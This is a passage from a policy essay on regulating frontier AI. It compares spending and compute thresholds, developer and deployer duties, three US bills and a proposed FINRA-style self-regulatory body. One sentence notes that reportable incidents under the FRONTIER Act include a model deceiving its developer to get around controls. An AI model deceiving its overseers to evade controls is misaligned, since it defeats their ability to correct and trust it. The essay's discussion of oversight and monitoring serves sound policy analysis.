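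Regular reports would help reveal gradual change. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a test cyberattack, and each monthly update adds two percentage points. A rule that required a report only when a single update changed the rate by at least five points would never require one, although after a year the model would succeed 34% of the time. Reports every six months would show 22% and then 34%.

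A high spending threshold also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour at least some transparency requirements for the companies covered but do not endorse a particular set of duties. The options they describe range from publishing information, through appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to constant inspection like that of nuclear power plants.

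A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to escape regulation by giving three subsidiaries $600 million each. The paper argues that courts can already look past such arrangements. For example, they can treat related companies as one in bankruptcy and labour cases, and banking law has tests of common control. The paper also argues that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. This is convincing for subsidiaries, and the banking record supports it, since the control test that relied partly on regulators' judgement lasted well. It would be harder to catch two separately owned companies that each spent $900 million and shared their results under a contract.

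### What a spending threshold misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a bigger problem, which is that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. If the cost of developing a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that first cost $1 billion would cost about $37 million three years later. A company could then spend far less than the threshold and still build a model that helps people make biological weapons.

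They write that they do not have "any very good answer" to this. If only a few companies built such models, a second company-based rule with a lower threshold could cover them, but they doubt that the number would stay small for long. Governments could strictly limit who may use or possess powerful models, but this would seriously restrict personal liberty and might have little effect unless other countries did the same. They most clearly support spending heavily to make essential infrastructure harder to attack, which would probably include using the most advanced AI for defence. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because the newest models may pose risks that older ones do not.

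A spending threshold also misses small firms that deploy powerful agents. A company with 20 employees could rent one of the best models, connect it to its customers' bank accounts and spend $5 million a year, 1/200 of the threshold. The agent could do a great deal of damage, but the company would have no duties under this law. The model's developer would have duties, and it could set conditions for its customers or cut them off. But the developer might not know what the agent was allowed to do, and it could not cut off a firm that had downloaded the model.

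This objection is not decisive, because Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose that a law for large developers be the only law. They leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that some rules about how people use AI may be justified. Regulating the company with 20 employees requires a rule based on what its agent decides.

### Dividing the duties

The obvious way to combine the two approaches is to make developers responsible for the model and deployers responsible for what they delegate to it. The rules would apply to developers based on their size or their models' capability, and to deployers based on the decisions they delegate.

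Which developers a law covers depends on whether it requires both triggers or either one. A start-up might spend $2 billion a year and have trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but have no revenue. Another developer might spend $1.5 billion a year but train all its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law that required both $500 million of revenue and a model above 10²⁶ would miss both developers. A law that required either a model above 10²⁶ or $1 billion of spending would cover both, but it would also cover more small companies as computing became cheaper. Requiring only one trigger therefore suits inexpensive duties, such as notifying the government. For expensive duties, such as a permanent outside evaluator, legislators have more reason to narrow the group, preferably using test results.

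The two sets of duties work better if information passes between developers and deployers. A deployer needs to know a model's weaknesses and to have notice before the developer changes it. The insurer in the register example needed 150 hours of expert time to test 300 claims, so it could not retest in time if the developer replaced the model without notice. Colorado's documentation duty and the EU's rules for customers that change a system's purpose cover only part of this exchange.

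Information about errors also has to go back to the developer. Suppose 300 insurers use the same model, and it misreads a type of receipt that appears in one claim in 2,000. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month would have about five such errors a month. If each insurer had experts check 300 claims, about 258 of the 300 insurers would find no error of this kind. Most of the other 42 or so would find just one and might reasonably treat it as an accident. If they all reported their errors, the developer would receive about 45 similar reports and could look for a common cause. The reports should also go to a regulator, because a developer might not want its customers to know about the fault. The reports could describe the type of error without including claimants' files.

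Shared information can also reduce duplicated work. Suppose a bank uses one model for 40 kinds of decision, testing the model for general weaknesses takes 200 hours, and testing each use takes another 20. If the bank repeated the general tests for every use, testing would take 8,800 hours in total. If the developer did them once and the bank could rely on the results, the total would be 1,000 hours, and other banks could use the same results. The bank would still have to check that the developer had tested the version it was using.

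A large developer that uses its own model to rank job applicants would have to follow both the rules for developers and the rules for hiring. That is reasonable, because the two sets of rules deal with different failures. It is harder to justify making the developer report one incident to several governments in different formats. Governments could accept each other's incident reports, much as Colorado accepts lenders' federal notices.

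Rules that divide duties between developers and deployers leave out companies that are neither. A start-up might build a claims agent on a large developer's model and sell it to insurers. The start-up chooses the agent's tools and writes its instructions, but it doesn't train the model or decide claims. If the agent pays the wrong people, the developer can blame the start-up's instructions, the start-up can blame the insurer's payment limit, and the insurer can say it bought a finished product. The law would have to give the start-up its own duties, at least to test the agent with its tools and to pass information between the developer and the insurer.

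Other gaps would remain even then. Rules for organisations that delegate regulated decisions would not cover someone who runs an agent for private purposes. Criminals using downloaded models will not file reports, and an insurer whose staff have stopped reading claims may not know that it has anything to report.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

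The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published trigger. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which had three tiers. A developer that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, which also had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counted with its affiliates over 36 months, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, for which the thresholds were $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess them continually. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in this tier.

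This bill required both triggers. The $1 billion covered three years, so a developer that spent $400 million a year could reach the "large" tier, though it would be well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in one year. But a developer with no model above 10²⁶ operations would have no duties however much it spent, and a start-up without revenue would have only the basic ones. The regulator could raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The computing threshold would need to be lowered over time, because better training methods produce capable models with fewer operations.

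The July bill covered more than the release of models. A large developer's framework had to address the theft of weights and the use of models inside the company. Reportable incidents included a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happened outside a planned test and materially increased catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use, at first for up to 45 days, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out this standard in its definitions. Assessors could easily disagree, because they would have to compare likely commercial benefits with a small chance of many deaths.

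LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original bill, which went to committee on 23 July. That version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan has since revised the bill, which now leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version.

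Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation. Approval before release could prevent a criminal from getting a dangerous model, but it would not be enough to stop a thief from copying the model during training, or to control a model the developer never meant to release.

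The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone harmed by an agent could then get compensation even if the business using it was small, and developers would have a reason to care what their customers allow agents to do. Liability might also lead to disputes over whether the model or the customer's permissions caused the harm.

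The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would combine the two approaches inside the developer, because it would be triggered by advanced models and would restrict which decisions the company may delegate. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would help show whether such a limit was working. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let federal evaluators ask developers for estimates of how much AI development work happens without human review.

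The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, who include one Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The power to halt dangerous models would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be about July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

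None of the three bills is law. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

| Proposal | What it attaches to | Harms it is best placed to prevent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | In the July version, a model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies with higher revenue and spending | Misuse, theft of weights, failures inside the developer | Original sent to committee in July; since revised |
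| **MONITOR Act** | The release of an advanced model | Misuse by outsiders | Announced on 3 December |
| **SAFE AI Act** | The development and deployment of frontier models, including inside the company | Misuse and failures inside the developer | Discussion draft |
| **Self-regulatory body** | A company that has a model above 10²⁶ operations; later, a capability test | Misuse and failures inside the developer | Under White House review in July |

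All of these proposals deal mainly with developers. A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not directly cover most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), and the July bill left rules about use to the states. A borrower wrongly refused a loan would still depend on laws like Colorado's. The United States could end up combining federal law for developers with state law for deployers, but the July bill did little to connect the two. A deployer would mostly have to rely on the developer's public transparency report, from which the developer could remove trade secrets and security information.

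### A self-regulatory body

The last proposal in the table comes from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, supervised by the SEC, that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, who must join and fund it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out how a similar body could regulate AI developers. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also backed the idea. Thomas cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a version that would answer to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. The White House's SI Force has since taken a more direct step, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

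Under Thomas's plan, any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. A government supervisor would later replace this threshold with a capability test. Members would not control the threshold, because established companies could then choose one that suited them. The supervisor could also name companies that had clearly arranged their business to avoid joining. This power resembles the Financial Stability Oversight Council's power to designate firms, so it might lead to a lawsuit like the one MetLife won.

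The body's examiners would audit developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, even if only their developer used them. Thomas expects such a body to write rules faster than a government agency could, and to pay for good engineers, who he estimates earn about $1 million a year.

The danger is that the industry would regulate itself too gently. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public members to 10 from the industry. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold much of its money. Developers also could not switch to a more lenient regulator, as banks could when they chose the Office of Thrift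 Supervision. These protections are sensible, but the independent members would still depend on technical staff who might have worked for the developers or hope to.

Thomas goes further than the congressional summaries on models that anyone can download. A developer abroad has little reason to follow American rules, so businesses that deploy its model in the United States would have to show that the model is safe. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. A business could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. These rules would cover an insurer that ran its claims agent on a downloaded model. But the supervisor would approve only the model, not the agent's authority, so the insurer could raise the agent's payment limit from $500 to $10,000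 without telling anyone.
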